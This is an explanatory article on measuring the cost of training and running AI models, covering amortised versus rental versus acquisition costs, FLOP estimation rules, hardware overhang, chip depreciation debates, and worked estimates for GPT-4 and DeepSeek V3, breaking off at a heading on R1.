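# Hardware overhang, compute reuse and the difficulty of measuring what AI models cost to train and run

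## What counts as the cost of an AI model

The cost of an AI model is what a developer spends to produce it and, on some definitions, to run it afterwards. A modern language model consists largely of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts these numbers step by step until the model predicts text well, using thousands of specialised chips connected in a cluster. Engineers call the work those chips do compute and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), mostly single additions and multiplications. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference, and it uses the same kinds of chips.

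Most published prices cover one training run. But the chips outlast the run, and the experiments that came before it may benefit several later models, so two careful people can agree on all the facts and still estimate very different costs for the same model. The long life of the chips also matters to people who forecast the effects of AI, who use the term "hardware overhang" for a situation where enough chips to run many copies of a powerful system already exist by the time someone first builds it.

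### One training run at four prices

Suppose a company buys 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. They would make up a cluster of about 50 megawatts, based on the conversion in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report from SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip market. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of server power requires about $30 billion of computing hardware, plus another $14 billion for buildings, land, cooling and electrical equipment. At that rate, the hardware for this cluster would cost about $1.5 billion.

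The company trains one model on all the chips for 73 days, a fifth of a year, using 42 million chip-hours. Suppose the chips stay useful for five years and rent for $4 an hour, slightly more than the $3.68 that SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists for Nvidia's older B200. Suppose also that experiments and abandoned runs took four times as much chip time as the final run, and that staff and data cost $200 million.

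| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost | 1/25 of the hardware's five-year life | $60 million |
| Rental cost | 42 million chip-hours at $4 | $168 million |
| Development cost | five runs' worth of chip time at $60 million each, plus $200 million | $500 million |
| Acquisition cost | the whole cluster | $1.5 billion |

The largest figure is 25 times the smallest. Electricity makes little difference, adding about $7 million to the run at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The development figure also depends on how the chip time is valued, and would rise to just over $1 billion at market rent.

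*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found the same spread in real clusters. Acquisition costs were ten to a hundred times the amortised costs, and cloud rental prices gave figures about twice the amortised cost on average. The paper recommends amortised cost for studying the long-term economics of training and deploying models, and acquisition cost for judging how much capital a newcomer needs. Renting reduces that need less than the table suggests, because AI labs usually take clusters of this size on contracts of four or five years, according to SemiAnalysis. Five years at $4 an hour would commit the tenant to about $4.2 billion.

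Amortised cost depends on a forecast of how long old chips will be worth running, although it looks like the most objective of the four measures. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year as better ones appear, which puts the cost of the hypothetical run at roughly $97 million instead of $60 million. Spreading the purchase price evenly over six years gives $50 million. SemiAnalysis reports that financial analysts used to criticise cloud companies for assuming six years, but then the hourly price of renting an ageing H100 chip for a year rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Higher rents raise the rental cost of a training run but lower its amortised cost, because old chips stay profitable for longer.

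### From experiments to customers

Development starts with experiments, in which researchers test ideas by training small models, generate artificial training text and carry out "derisking runs", which are rehearsals for the expensive run to come. In pretraining, the developer then feeds the model trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts the parameters to predict each token from the ones before it. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Developers often then distil the model by training a smaller "student" on the outputs or output probabilities of the large "teacher". The last stage is serving, or running the model for users, which may continue for years.

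The final training run is the pretraining and post-training of the released model, excluding preparatory work. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a project's total compute is 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, relying mainly on evidence about three language models from 2020 to 2022. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used company budgets instead and found higher multiples. Final runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. These percentages imply that total spending on research and development compute was about 4 to 10 times the spending on final runs.

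The two estimates measure different things, which probably explains much of the gap between them. A company's research budget also pays for models it never releases and for research that no particular model needed. Denain and Wu also measure spending in dollars, whereas the lower range is in FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation.

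A model's final training run can use less compute than an earlier model's even when its whole development uses more. Epoch AI judged that this was probably true of OpenAI's GPT-5 compared with the earlier GPT-4.5, since the company's annual spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

### Estimating compute from a model's size

Outsiders rarely see a developer's bills. They can often find out, or guess, how many parameters a model has (N) and how many tokens the developer trained it on (D), and two rules of thumb turn these into compute:

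Training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Inference FLOP ≈ 2 × N for each token

Both originate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, hence the 2. Training requires this forward pass and then a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation because, as *CWM* (2025) explains, it has to calculate the effect of changing each layer's inputs as well as its weights. It therefore adds 4 operations to the forward pass's 2, which gives the 6. In models that send each token through only some of their parameters, N is the number of parameters each token uses.

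Suppose each chip in the invented cluster can perform at most 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and achieves 30% of that in practice. Over 42 million chip-hours, the cluster performs about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to train a model with 1 trillion parameters on about 19 trillion tokens. The finished model needs 2 trillion FLOP to process each token, a third of what training takes per token. Serving overtakes training in total compute once customers have used more than three times as many tokens as the developer trained on, or about 57 trillion.

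Denain and Wu convert FLOP to dollars by dividing the total by the number of FLOP a chip actually delivers in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly price. The number delivered is the weakest part of the estimate. For pretraining, they assume it is between 15% and 35% of the chip's peak, and that range alone changes the result by more than a factor of two. Inference tends to use chips less fully than training, so a FLOP of inference usually costs more than a FLOP of pretraining.

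The rules also omit the work of relating each token to the earlier ones in its context. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this work because most of their contexts were only 1,024 tokens long. As a fraction of 2N, it is roughly the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model). With a width of 10,000 and a context of 100,000 tokens, the omitted work is more than 80% of 2N, so 2N leaves out nearly half of the total. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) keeps the factor of 6 but adds a term for sequence length.

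### Four kinds of reuse

Accountants call an expense that goes into more than one product a joint cost. If a sheep farmer sells both wool and mutton, for example, there is no way to measure how much of the feed went into the wool. AI developers have the same problem whenever they reuse hardware, weights, outputs or research results that they have already paid for.

After the 73-day training run, the invented cluster can serve customers or train the next model. Allocating the purchase price by chip-hours charges the run $60 million. But if the company could have served all its customers with 6,000 chips, and bought the other 18,000 only because training needed them all at the same time, training is the reason for about $1.1 billion of the purchase. In that case, $60 million seems far too low. Both ways of allocating the cost are reasonable, but their results differ by a factor of almost 19.

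A developer can also start a new model from the weights of an old one. If three products share a pretrained base that cost $60 million, that cost could be split evenly, at $20 million each, or counted entirely toward the first product, leaving the others with only the cost of their own extra training. Under the even split, launching a fourth product would reduce the first product's share to $15 million, even though its training had ended long before.

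The range of possible figures is even wider when a model is trained on another model's outputs. The invented model could use 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, under 2% of its own training compute, to write 1 trillion tokens of training text for a student model. The student's total could include only that compute, or also part of the compute used to train the teacher. Counting only the compute used to write the text seems fair if the company built the teacher to sell to customers and distilled it as an afterthought. If the company built the teacher in order to distil it, that count leaves out nearly all the compute needed to produce the text.

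The cost of research is the hardest to assign to any one model or company. An experiment that exposes a bad design saves money on every later model, including competitors' models once they learn of the result. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, and so should use a larger share of their research compute for final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% does not. MiniMax's share also depends on one family of video models. Excluding those models' final runs lowers it to about 12%, which is an underestimate because the total still includes research on them. Data from three companies is not enough to settle whether the prediction is right.

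An hour of chip time spent on training is unavailable to customers, so the chip-hour is a natural unit for dividing costs, though people dispute it. Weights, outputs and findings have no comparable unit because they are not used up. Without choosing a rule for dividing costs, one can still estimate either the marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of one more model given everything already paid for, or the cost to someone starting with nothing. Any figure between the two reflects a decision about who should pay.

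Joint costs affect how large a model developers build. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper, describes a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the standard guide. The invented run is close to this ratio. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio is best only for a fixed training budget, and many developers train small models for much longer because small models are cheap to run.

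*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) gives a worked example. A model with 7 billion parameters is trained on 276 billion tokens and then processes 200 billion tokens for its users. A model with 5.4 billion parameters, trained on 367 billion tokens, reaches the same quality and needs 2.6% less compute for training and serving combined. By the two rules of thumb, the smaller model takes slightly more compute to train and 23% less to serve. The only purpose of the extra training is to reduce the compute needed for serving, yet any ordinary account would count it as training.

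### Hardware overhang

*Hardware overhang* (2018), a short page from AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, defines an overhang as a situation in which "enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists" by the time someone develops the software. If the owners of that hardware switch it to AI, many powerful systems soon run alongside the first. If the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, powerful systems stay rare for a time.

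The idea of a hardware overhang predates its definition. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post on a talk by Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman, tied it to whether hardware or software is holding AI back. If the obstacle is hardware, the first human-level system will take up most of the largest computer its builders can afford, leaving little capacity for copies. If the obstacle is software, chips keep improving while researchers look for the missing idea, and once they find it there is enough hardware to run many copies at once.

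Today's AI models take far more hardware to train than to run. A developer may need every chip it can get to train a model, and once training ends, all those chips are free to run it. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point against people who hoped that using chips as fast as they appear would prevent an overhang. Their argument assumes that a system takes as much hardware to run as to build.

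Other writers use the term, or the similar term "compute overhang", for different things. LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this vocabulary developed, describes a "computing overhang" as a situation in which new algorithms use existing computers far more efficiently. Its example is a production-planning benchmark that became 43 million times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

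Overhang can also mean that the size of the largest training run could jump quickly because developers have been spending much less than they could. *Are we in an AI overhang?* argued that OpenAI's GPT-3 would prompt projects a hundred times larger within months. In one variant, a legal pause on training causes the jump because chips keep improving during the pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for a precedent and found no good one. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled around the Second World War and rose sharply in the 1960s when drivers gained access to jet engines.

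The post *Taboo "compute overhang"* says that the term has no agreed meaning. Its author asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers, the most common being that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post calls that notion useless because, with good enough methods, very little hardware would be enough. It suggests the training-run sense as the best candidate for a standard definition, but recommends avoiding the term or defining it each time. The objection to the most common answer does not apply to the 2018 definition, which fixes the methods by counting how many copies of the first powerful system actually built could run on existing chips.

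## GPT-4: one training run priced in several ways

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, without saying what hardware it had used or what it had paid. Outsiders had to estimate the cost, starting with the chips. Cottier and colleagues did this for GPT-4 and 40 other models. Their paper is best known for finding that the cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and for predicting a billion-dollar run by 2027. The models it covers are now long out of date, but Epoch AI still prices new ones in much the same way.

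### From chip-hours to dollars

The calculation starts with chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. For GPT-4, the usual inputs come from an unofficial description that leaked in 2023. Metaverse Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens*, a repost of that description, lists about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days, or 54 to 60 million chip-hours. It also gives the training compute, 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the share of peak speed the chips achieved, 32% to 36%. An A100 performs at most 312 trillion operations a second, so at 34% of peak the run would need about 56 million chip-hours. The two estimates agree, but this is weak evidence that either is right because both rely on the same leak.

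Cottier and colleagues next price the chips, using the earliest price they can find, which for the A100 was $15,000 in 2020. They multiply this by 1.66 to cover the rest of the server, including ordinary processors, memory and links between chips, because Nvidia's price for an eight-chip server was 1.66 times the price of eight single chips. They then multiply by 1.23 to cover the network between servers, which they assume makes up 19% of a cluster's cost.

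The chips had lost value by the time training began. The model's loss of 28% a year reflects how fast chips were improving: a dollar spent on new ones bought about 38% more computation each year. After two years a chip is worth 52% of its price:

Value at start of training = purchase price ÷ 10^(0.14 × age in years)

Age runs from 90 days after the chip went on sale, to allow for delivery. For the A100 that means August 2020, which makes the chips about 1.75 years old when GPT-4's training began, around May 2022. The run then pays for the value that the chips lose while it lasts:

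Amortised hardware cost ≈ value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.322

Dividing by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, converts chip-hours to chip-years. The 0.322 is the yearly rate at which the chips are losing value when training starts, calculated as 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10. Treating the loss as linear overstates the cost of a three-month run by about 4%, but it lets outsiders use the formula for models whose chip-hours they can estimate from FLOP, without knowing how many chips ran for how long.

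Electricity is the last item. The paper assumes that servers draw 75% of their maximum power on average, and that cooling and power distribution add 10% at a data centre like Microsoft's, where OpenAI trained GPT-4. Nvidia rates its eight-chip A100 server at 6.5 kilowatts, so each chip draws about 0.67 kilowatts on average, including its share of the server, cooling and power distribution.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
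|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 25,000 chips × 95 days × 24 | 57 million |
| Price per chip, with server and network | $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 | $30,600 |
| Price of the cluster | $30,600 × 25,000 | $766 million |
| Value per chip at start of training | $30,600 ÷ 10^(0.14 × 1.75) | $17,400 |
| Hardware cost of the run | $17,400 × 6,500 chip-years × 0.322 | $36.5 million |
| Electricity | 57 million × 0.67 kWh × $0.08 | $3 million |
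| Amortised cost of the run | hardware plus electricity | about $40 million |

The paper's own figures are $40 million for the run and $800 million for the cluster, so the leaked inputs are probably close to the ones the paper used.

### Rent, ownership and staff

Cottier and colleagues also priced training runs at what a cloud company would charge for the same chip-hours. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, first published those rental estimates, and the blog Smart AI Trends (2026) reports a figure of $78 million for GPT-4. A third method covers all of development, including experiments and staff.

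| What the figure covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final run, amortised hardware and electricity | $40 million |
| Final run, at cloud rental prices | $78 million |
| All development, amortised hardware only | $90 million |
| All development, with staff and electricity | roughly $140–190 million |
| Purchase of the cluster | $800 million |

The paper's text gives no single figure for GPT-4's total development cost. The range in the table comes from dividing the $90 million by 64% and by 47%, the highest and lowest shares of cost that went to hardware in the four models the paper analyzed this way. Staff accounted for 29% to 49% and energy for 2% to 6%. The staff estimate starts from the 284 contributors OpenAI had named and assumes that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their working time on the project, at about $330,000 for a full-time year. Much of that pay was OpenAI equity, whose value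 in 2022 was unknown. Without equity, the staff share falls to between 19% and 33%.

On average, chips account for 44% of the amortised cost of the final training run alone. The rest of the server, including the seller's markup, accounts for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and electricity for 9%.

Renting chips for GPT-4's 57 million chip-hours would cost $78 million, or $1.37 an hour, compared with about 70 cents an hour for the owner. Rental prices tend to overstate what a large developer pays, because it usually owns its chips or has a private agreement with a cloud company, as OpenAI had with Microsoft. List prices are also negotiable, and some of the quotes cloud companies gave for the study were well below their published rates. The study therefore uses the discounted price for a three-year commitment, even for training runs that lasted a few months.

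But rent also pays for things that an owner cannot avoid and that the $40 million leaves out, such as the building, its maintenance and interest on the money tied up in the chips. In its model of a large data centre, Epoch AI charges 24% of the price of servers and networking each year, and 13% of the price of the facility, to cover wear and a return on the investment. Applying those rates to GPT-4's cluster, and using Epoch AI's assumption elsewhere of $14 million per megawatt for buildings and equipment, gives about $48 million for hardware and $10 million for the facility. Electricity brings the cost of the run to about $61 million. This estimate is rough because it applies 2026 rates to a 2022 cluster, but it suggests that around half of the gap between $40 million and $78 million reflects real costs to the owner.

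Only two models in the paper can be checked against actual bills. BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, had a grant of about €3 million. Its final training run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests the run cost about $1.2 million. The amortised method gave $0.8 million and the rental method $2 million. Meta trained OPT-175B for 793.5 hours at a reported $2,500 an hour, or about $2 million. The amortised method gave $0.7 million and the rental method $1.5 million. The amortised figure was too low both times, although Meta's hourly rate looks more like a cloud price than an owner's cost, which would favour the rental method.

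### How far off the figures could be

For models trained on Nvidia-style chips, the paper gives the amortised cost a 90% error range of 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, so GPT-4's final run could have cost between $12 million and $160 million. The purchase price of the cluster is easier to estimate because it doesn't depend on the length of the run or the life of the chips. Its range is 0.5 to 2 times the central estimate, or $400 million to $1.6 billion.

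Google's models are even harder to price, because Google designs its own chips and does not sell them. Cottier and colleagues settled on about $5,000 a chip, the geometric mean of a guess at the manufacturing cost and the price of an equivalent Nvidia chip. On that basis, Gemini Ultra cost $30 million, less than GPT-4, although Gemini Ultra used more compute. They attribute the difference partly to the markup that Google avoids and partly to the age of its chips, which in their cost model had lost about half their value before training began.

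Later estimates are also based on few facts. For one large OpenAI run in 2024, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, 90 to 165 days of training and $1.50 to $3 for each chip-hour. Multiplying the three low values gives a cost of $130 million, and multiplying the three high ones gives $1.2 billion. The true values are unlikely to be all low or all high, but narrowing the ranges would require better information about the cluster.

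### How long a chip stays useful

The assumed useful life of the chips seems to have little effect on the estimates. When Cottier and colleagues assumed that chips lose value more slowly, average costs fell by 15%, and when they assumed a faster decline, costs rose by 10%. Even an extreme rate, at which a chip loses half its value every year, raised costs by only 30%. When chips lose value faster, a training run uses up a larger share of their value, but this is offset by their being worth less when the run starts. For chips that are already 1.75 years old, the formula gives GPT-4 a hardware cost of at most about $42 million at any rate of decline.

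That stability depends on the chips really having lost value between 2020 and 2022. The paper itself lists the A100 at $12,500 in 2022, 17% below its 2020 price, but its formula reduces the chip's value by 43% by the time GPT-4's training began. If the 2022 price is used as the starting value and everything else is unchanged, the run costs about $57 million.

Most company accounts instead spread the purchase price evenly over a fixed number of years, so the annual expense depends on the number chosen. In late 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for foreseeing the 2008 housing crash, publicly accused the big technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming that chips last too long. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to the National Law Review, he thought the chips' true economic life was two to three years, while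 the companies were using four to six.

The companies had been lengthening the useful lives of their servers for years, from three or four years to five or six. In early 2025 Amazon cut the life of some equipment from six years to five because AI technology was changing so quickly, while Meta raised the life of most of its servers to five and a half. Critics took this as proof that managers pick whatever number suits them, but Cooper (2026) disagrees in *Hyperscaler depreciation*. Useful life in accounting is the time a particular company expects to use an asset. A company that plans to sell its servers after three years can subtract the expected resale price from the cost it depreciates, so different lives may produce similar yearly charges. Managers who assume too long a life also have to record the shortfall eventually. Amazon had to record about $920 million in extra charges when it retired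 equipment early.

A chip can fail physically or be retired while it still works, and the evidence on the two points to different lifespans. On physical failure, Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* (October 2025) argues for a life of one to three years, partly because an unnamed Google engineer said that chips under normal AI workloads survive one or two. Records from large computing centres contradict this. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that one American research cluster replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year. Cloud companies kept three older Nvidia chip models in service for seven to nine years and retired them while they still worked.

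Obsolescence is the better argument for a short chip life. Nvidia brings out a much faster generation every 12 to 18 months, and data centres have limited power, so a working chip can be worth scrapping if a new one would earn several times as much from the same electricity. Nvidia answers that old chips move from training to inference and then to less demanding scientific work, and find buyers at each stage. Kshirsagar replied in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (December 2025) that there were too few such buyers to absorb the supply. He cited rental prices, which had fallen from over $8 an hour to $2.10 for the H100 and had dropped to $1.35 for the A100. At those prices, he wrote, customers were paying little more than the cost of operating the chips.

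The last claim is hard to reconcile with the A100's power use. An A100 uses about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of electricity per hour, which costs about 5 cents at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Buildings, maintenance and staff add to this, but they would have to cost more than a dollar per A100-hour to bring the total near $1.35.

H100 rents then reversed direction and rose steeply, as already mentioned. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* describes a smaller rise in China over roughly the same period. Kshirsagar had expected H100s to become uneconomic at any price once the next generation, Blackwell, arrived in volume. SemiAnalysis reports that Blackwell chips now produce 30 times as many tokens a second on demanding work as the H100's generation did a year earlier, yet H100 rents still rose. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks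 for the Wrong Reason?* (2026), the head of the cloud company CoreWeave says that most of his customers sign for five years and that older chips are holding their price. Software also helps, because improvements written for new chips can speed up old ones too, as analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) pointed out.

However, high rents during a shortage do not show how long chips will last in a normal market. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) separates several meanings of a chip's value that the two sides tend to mix up, including what the company paid for it, what it could sell it for and what the same computing capability would cost today. GPT-4 illustrates the last one. According to the leaked description, 8,192 H100s could have repeated the pretraining in about 55 days for around $21 million, a third of the $63 million it gives for the original run at $1 per A100-hour. By that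 measure, the old cluster had lost much of its value within a year of finishing GPT-4, even though its owner could keep renting it out at a profit for years.

### GPT-4 with a short and a long chip life

The effect of the dispute is easy to see if we spread the $30,600 price of each chip evenly over its life, as companies do in their accounts. Training GPT-4 used about 6,500 chip-years, so the hardware charge is $199 million divided by the chip's life in years. The figures below add $3 million for electricity.

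| Assumed life | Who uses or suggests it | GPT-4's final run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | low end of Burry's range | $103 million |
| 3 years | high end of Burry's range | $69 million |
| 5 years | Amazon, for some servers since 2025 | $43 million |
| 6 years | high end of company practice | $36 million |
| 8 years | age at which Microsoft's cloud retired the V100, the A100's predecessor | $28 million |

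If the chips last two years, the run costs more than it would at cloud rental prices, which would mean that whoever rented out A100s at $1.37 an hour was losing money.

The outcome for the A100 is now partly known. In December 2025, more than five years after its launch, it still rented for $1.35 an hour, or about $11,800 a year if rented constantly. Under the paper's formula, the same chip, with its share of the server and network, would have been worth about $5,500. Even if the chip were rented only half the time, a year's rent would have exceeded that. Assumed lives of two or three years were therefore too short for the chips that trained GPT-4. If the leaked chip count is right, $30–45 million seems a fair range for the cost of the hardware and electricity.

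This result may not hold for newer chips, because A100 owners happened to buy just before an enormous rise in demand, and a company that buys at 2026 prices may not see another. Spreading a chip's cost evenly also assigns as much to its last year as to its first. Zeoli argues that chips earn most of their money early. If so, early runs such as GPT-4's should be assigned more of the cost than the table shows. The A100's rent seems to have fallen little between the two dates, from $1.37 to $1.35, but the comparison is loose because the first figure was a discounted price from a large cloud company and the second was a market average.

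### The price of a gigawatt

GPT-4's cluster drew about 20 megawatts. Developers now plan data centres in gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre, as of May 2026, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the up-front cost was $44 billion. The newer estimate is for a site owned by a large American cloud company and filled with Nvidia's GB200 servers, which account for 60% of the total cost over time.

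Other estimates differ from one another by more than Epoch AI's estimate changed. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion per gigawatt from the broker Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein thought Nvidia was looking ahead to future chips. For the generation after Blackwell, the manufacturer Foxconn expects up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Foxconn also expects the hardware to depreciate by $7.8 billion a year, six times the $1.3 billion power bill. Its 3,557 racks cost $9.1 million each, or about $32 billion in total, which implies a life of just over four years, shorter than most cloud companies assume.

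How long the computing equipment lasts affects the yearly cost more than operating costs do. Epoch AI estimates $8.5 billion a year after spreading the purchases over time and adding interest. The figure rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. That $6 billion difference is more than six times the annual operating costs, which include electricity, maintenance and labour.

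A gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, or about $23 million a day, so the $40 million estimate for GPT-4's final run would cover less than two days. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Atlanta site could already complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month. Developers have not put all of this capacity into single runs. A gigawatt site costs nearly 50 times as much as GPT-4's cluster, but Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's amortised estimates, puts the most expensive run up to July 2026 at about ten times the cost of GPT-4's.

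## DeepSeek V3 and R1: what the $5.6 million figure covers

Estimates of GPT-4's cost rely on a leak, but DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, published the chip-hours used to train its V3 model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and followed it a month later with R1, a model built on V3 that reasons at length before answering. Investors then began to worry about cheap competition for the leading American companies. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost 17% of its value, or almost $600 billion, the biggest one-day loss for any company in American history according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*.

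### Fifty-seven days on 2,048 chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under American export rules, with the same computing power but slower links between chips. If every stage used the whole cluster, dividing a stage's chip-hours by 2,048 gives its length.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on 2,048 chips |
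|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million | 54 days |
| Extension to longer contexts | 119,000 | $238,000 | 2.4 days |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 | 2.4 hours |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million | 57 days |

DeepSeek's reported chip-hours fit what outsiders know about V3, though some commentators suspected the company of hiding a much larger run. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, pretraining needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI found that the reported cluster could plausibly do this much computation in the reported time and saw no evidence of underreporting. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own formulas to predict 2.5 million chip-hours, about 10% below DeepSeek's total.

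The $2 hourly rate is less certain, because DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres and probably didn't rent the GPUs. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists $2.49 to $2.69 an hour for H100s rented on demand in April 2026, which would bring V3's cost to about $7 million. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* estimates that owning an H100 cost a large cloud company $1.17 an hour in July 2026. At that rate, V3 would have cost $3.3 million.

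Buying the cluster would have cost roughly 10 to 22 times as much as the run. SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek's whole stock of chips, discussed below, averages about $27,000 a chip, including its share of the server, or $55 million for 2,048 chips. That average includes older and weaker chips, so the H800s probably cost more. If each cost $30,000, and the server and network added as much as Cottier and colleagues assumed for GPT-4, the cluster would have cost $125 million.

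DeepSeek's total covers only the official training of V3. The main omission, which DeepSeek disclosed, is the cost of "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a model and train it again to see how much that part contributes. The total also leaves out salaries and the cost of collecting and cleaning 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

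### Why V3 needed so few chip-hours

Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100s, 11 times as many chip-hours as V3, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates its performance as comparable to V3's or worse. The main reason for the gap is a design called mixture of experts. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. V3 has 671 billion, but most of them belong to "experts", small parallel networks in each layer. A routing step sends each token to one expert that all tokens share and to 8 of the other 256, so each token uses only 37 billion parameters, an eleventh of Llama's number. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, about 15 trillion tokens each, so this difference alone is enough to explain the gap in chip-hours.

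DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles their speed. Eight bits can represent only a narrow range of values, so scaling a set of numbers to fit one very large value can make the others much less precise. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an extreme value affected only its own group, and added up the results at higher precision. Sensitive parts of the model, including the routing, stayed in 16 or 32 bits.

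DeepSeek first tested its 8-bit training method on two smaller models, which it trained on about a trillion tokens. Their prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic. Outsiders can estimate the size of this experiment, unlike most of those the $5.6 million figure excludes. The larger test model resembled DeepSeek's previous model, V2, which uses 21 billion parameters per token. Training such a model twice, once in each format, takes about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 8% of the compute for V3's pretraining.

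Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek developed for V2, mainly reduces the cost of running the model. While a language model writes, it stores numbers for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. In a long conversation this store, known as the KV cache, can take up much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's method keeps a compressed version instead. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, put the reduction at about 93%, which leaves room for many more conversations on each chip. The method requires extra arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, relating a new token to earlier ones takes as much arithmetic as applying the model's parameters once V3's context reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 for Llama 3 70B. Patel and colleagues report that a team took several months to develop the method, and the $5.6 million figure for V3 excludes that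 time.

### How hard the chips worked

Epoch AI estimated that V3's chips achieved only about 23% of their peak speed in pretraining. This assumes a version of the H800 that can perform 1.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, and the percentage would be lower for a faster version. Epoch AI concluded that the cost of the run was puzzlingly high.

Its explanation is that mixture of experts saves arithmetic but adds traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers. In almost every layer, a chip sends a list of 7,168 numbers for each token to eight experts, most of them on other chips. These messages total about 10²⁰ bytes over the whole run, enough to fill the links between servers for 11 days. The results also have to come back, and the backward pass repeats the exchange. Without countermeasures, communication alone could have taken longer than the 55 days of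 pretraining.

DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that lets a chip calculate with one batch of data while it sends and receives another. They also restricted each token to experts on at most four servers, because links inside a server are about three times as fast as links between servers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the remaining communication overhead as close to zero. That is hard to reconcile with a utilisation of 23%, although other things can also slow a chip down.

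A comparison with Llama suggests that these efforts roughly made up for the speed lost to the mixture-of-experts design. Dividing each model's training FLOP by its chip-hours gives almost the same speed for both, around 340 trillion operations a second per chip. DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic should have made its training much faster per chip than Llama's, which used 16-bit arithmetic. The mixture-of-experts design seems to have cancelled out that advantage, while still cutting the number of operations by a factor of 11.

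### R1's $294,000

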